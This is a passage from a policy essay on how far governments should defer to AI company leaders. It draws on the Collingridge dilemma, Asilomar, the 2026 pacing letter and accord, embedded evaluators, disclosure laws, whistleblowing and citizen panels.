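Generality makes both sides of the dilemma worse. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release, so its effects take longer to learn. People also come to depend on it faster, since thousands of products may run on one model. It is then harder to change, because a change that fixes one product may break another. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched a newer model. This was technically easy, but users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and so many protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

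Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Technical leaders can therefore do most good by speaking up before an irreversible step, such as releasing a model for download, even though they have the least evidence to offer at that point.

### Biologists at Asilomar

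A group of biologists came closer than most to escaping the dilemma. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, using a method that would work with almost any gene. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He dropped the plan after a colleague objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

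In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide how the work could resume. They agreed on stricter safeguards for experiments they judged more dangerous. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, urged them to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

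Asilomar supports the first two reasons well. Biologists noticed the danger first, and only a biologist was likely to think of weakening the bacteria as a safeguard. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The feared accidents never happened, so the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years and nobody learned how well the safeguards would have worked.

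The biologists also had it easier than today's AI developers. They worked mainly on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, and at the time there was hardly any industry to object.

### The promises and worries of 2014 and 2015

DeepMind's founders also acted early. When Google bought the company in January 2014, they asked it to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Business Insider's *Google* reports that in 2015 Google still refused to name the board's members. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised to make the names public "in due course", but two years later they had still not appeared. In the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*, a 2015 interview, co-founder Demis Hassabis described the ethics committee as something Google was setting up, so outsiders could not tell whether it had started work. The board may have given good advice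 in private, but it contributed nothing to public discussion, and nobody outside could judge whether it had ever stopped anything.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, invited AI researchers, economists and lawyers to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, including Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk. Musk also gave the institute $10 million, from which it funded 37 research projects that year. The meeting helped make safety a respectable subject for AI researchers. The signatories did not ask for any rule or limit on anyone's work, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

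In his BBC interview, Hassabis went further than the letter. He worried less about people who deliberately built dangerous systems than about unintended effects, "something you might have missed". This worry is close to the argument about unlisted uses. He wanted people to debate such concerns immediately, "decades before" AI had any real power, but thought it "much too early" for regulation because nobody yet knew what to regulate. He expected another ten years of experiments to show what the rules might contain.

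Hassabis was right about the kind of problem but too relaxed about the timing. GPT-3 arrived in five years, and the AI Act that the European Commission proposed a year later didn't mention general-purpose models. A law written in 2015 would probably have fitted today's systems even worse, but he could have proposed something short of regulation, such as publishing what the ethics board discussed.

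At a conference that summer, Suleyman called existential risk "a real distraction" from the core questions of ethics and safety. Attention to human extinction can crowd out more immediate problems, such as biased software. He was less convincing when he compared AI to washing machines and tractors, which people control and whose abilities they limit. A washing machine has one purpose, while DeepMind was trying to build systems that could learn almost anything.

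In 2015, a government that wanted to defer to technical leaders would have heard conflicting views. One founder of DeepMind called for an early debate about distant dangers, while another complained that the debate had gone too far.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

By July 2026 many of these people thought the time for debate was running out. The 1,171 employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace such work.

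Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and that Meta declined to comment. That headline overstates the request. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked governments to prepare a way of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could therefore sign while disagreeing about almost everything else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

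In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to slow down because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, who now runs xAI, also supported the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

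Governments were much less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China and keep an American monopoly. On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press, though as company heads they can't commit any country to anything.

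Amodei's remarks about timing resemble Hassabis's. Amodei wrote that the pause some people had called for in 2023 made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, the July signatories were warning that competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Each of these judgements may have been correct at the time. Together, they are a fair description of Collingridge's dilemma by the people facing it, who thought it was too early to act in 2015 and 2023 and very hard to act alone in 2026.

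Six days after the Security Council briefing, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. The accord is a page long and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

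The signatories have since agreed that each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and that its board committee should meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which describes a meeting on 3 December. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Neither the agreed dates nor the task force limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

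In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and wider controls on pace. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the requirements would have enough force, since a company that wanted to write an empty risk report probably could.

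### Commercial interest

Amodei's critics point out that he has a great deal to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he writes but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that makes every company test its models as Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. The rule may still be a good one, but people need grounds for accepting it other than Amodei's word.

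Companies can influence rules without anyone lying. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry might shape regulation to its own benefit. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which questions get discussed. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. Seventeen interviews can show how companies might gain influence, but not how often they succeed. The experts mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas Amodei is asking for new ones. He could still be setting the agenda, because a debate about the speed of research leaves less room for one about fake images or lonely teenagers.

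Other companies have tried harder to avoid rules. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described an industry push to stop American states from passing their own AI laws, and political funds set up by Meta and others to support friendly candidates. OpenAI had also subpoenaed several non-profits. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the funds would oppose Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two state legislators who had sponsored AI safety bills and were running for Congress. But Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, partly from people who worry about AI. Transformer also saw little evidence that a similar cryptocurrency fund had swung elections.

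### Outside evaluators

Companies themselves favour a remedy of letting outsiders check their work. Anthropic's version is the more generous so far. In October it gave six people from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, laptops, desks and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without approval. The company can still redact narrow categories of information, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

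An earlier, separate METR project shows what such access can achieve. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes the result, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. It also found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have discovered this without the company's help, and it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

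METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers can't check either. METR complained that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

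OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside the company and may explain publicly what limits they worked under. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors can interview and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September.

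Outside researchers also need enough time to make use of their access. The three who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that they judged the agents much less reliable than human researchers.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators can remain independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid employees of AI companies to end up applying for jobs at those companies, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. The comparison is only partly fair, because Enron paid Andersen large fees, while METR lives on donations and takes no payment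 from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. His worry about future jobs still stands, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. The November report suggests that evaluators can find things out despite these pressures. A law could stop companies from choosing the questions or withdrawing access after a bad report.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Lawmakers can also force companies to publish reports. Amodei concedes the weakness of voluntary reports in his September essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

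Compulsory disclosure has worked well for pollution. In 1986 the US Congress ordered factories to report how much of some 300 chemicals they released each year. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in little more than a decade, although some of the fall came from changes in how firms counted. The law covered a fixed list of chemicals, measured in pounds. No such list exists for general-purpose models, so it is hard to write a law that makes a company report things it has not looked for.

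Employees can fill some of that gap because they know what the company left out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, that person claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed as a result.

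Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but it is too early to tell how well it works. The July letter doesn't test the law, because signing a statement alongside one's chief executive takes little courage. Protection matters more to an engineer who thinks the chief executive is wrong, and it will help only if that engineer has noticed the problem.

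### Knowing the tool and knowing the users

Technical leaders would have a second weakness even if they had no money at stake. They know how a model works, but they can infer little from that about what schools, hospitals or lonely people will do with it. OpenAI's experts on language models ranked political propaganda as a greater risk than spam for dubious medicines, and Geoffrey Hinton's knowledge of neural networks did not help him predict what would happen to radiologists' jobs.

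The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a similar failure among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. Rain brought radioactive caesium down on their hills after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks, because their evidence came from clay soils that lock caesium in. But the hills were peaty, so the grass kept taking it up, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. The scientists also penned sheep on treated plots to test a remedy. They knew far more about caesium than the farmers did but lacked their experience of keeping hill sheep. The farmers warned that these sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later gave up the experiment.

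For AI, the equivalent of the farmers would be teachers, doctors, fraud investigators and helpline workers. A helpline worker, for example, could tell a developer that callers have started quoting a chatbot's advice, well before any test would detect it. But companies now recruit outside testers mainly for their knowledge of weapons, hacking or AI itself. Those skills help testers find dangerous abilities but are much less useful for noticing a change in how teenagers talk to each other.

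### Who may decide

No one elected the heads of AI companies. An expert can estimate that a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone cause a disaster, but whether the public should accept that chance in return for better medicines is a question about values. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say". Karpf objects that the industry would still draft the rules under which society has its say.

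One way to give the public a say is to have a small group of ordinary people hear the evidence and make a recommendation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this a year after Asilomar, when Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, none of whom worked on the technique. For several months they listened to scientists argue both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council made this law. The residents followed the biology and did not panic, although some scientists had predicted that laypeople would do otherwise. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

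The residents succeeded partly because they had a narrow question, plenty of time and a council with the power to act on the answer. Panels on AI have had fewer of these advantages. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained a small model on the public's rules and found it somewhat less biased than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and equally good at language and mathematics. This shows that a developer can build the public's answers into a model. But Anthropic chose the question and could ignore the result, and no one asked the participants whether the company should build more powerful models.

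A panel can decide how much caution people want about unlisted uses, though it can't foresee those uses any better than an engineer can. Its decision has more authority when an elected body is required to respond.

### Including, deferring or disclosing

The argument does not support deferring to technical leaders, because it starts from the fact that they do not know what people will do with their systems. They have also disagreed with one another about the dangers since at least 2015. Their commercial interests are another reason to check what they say, but the conclusion would hold even if they had no such interests.

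Technical leaders have to take part in the discussion in person, so that others can question them and they can suggest changes that nobody else would think of. Disclosure alone would let people without shares in the companies draw the conclusions, but outsiders often don't know which figures matter. For that reason, METR had to interview Anthropic's researchers as well as read their data. The idea of using weakened bacteria came out of a discussion at Asilomar between people who understood the organism, and it is hard to see how a disclosure form would have produced it. Technical leaders' attendance should not depend on goodwill, because DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's terms for its assessors both show how much weaker a voluntary promise can become.

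Technical leaders should take part because they are the first to learn what their systems can do. Their role is to give evidence and then carry out what is decided. Elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, and university researchers who take no money from the companies can help them interpret the evidence. Teachers, doctors and fraud investigators have an equally good claim to be heard, since they are the first to learn how people use the systems, but at present hardly anyone is obliged to listen to them.
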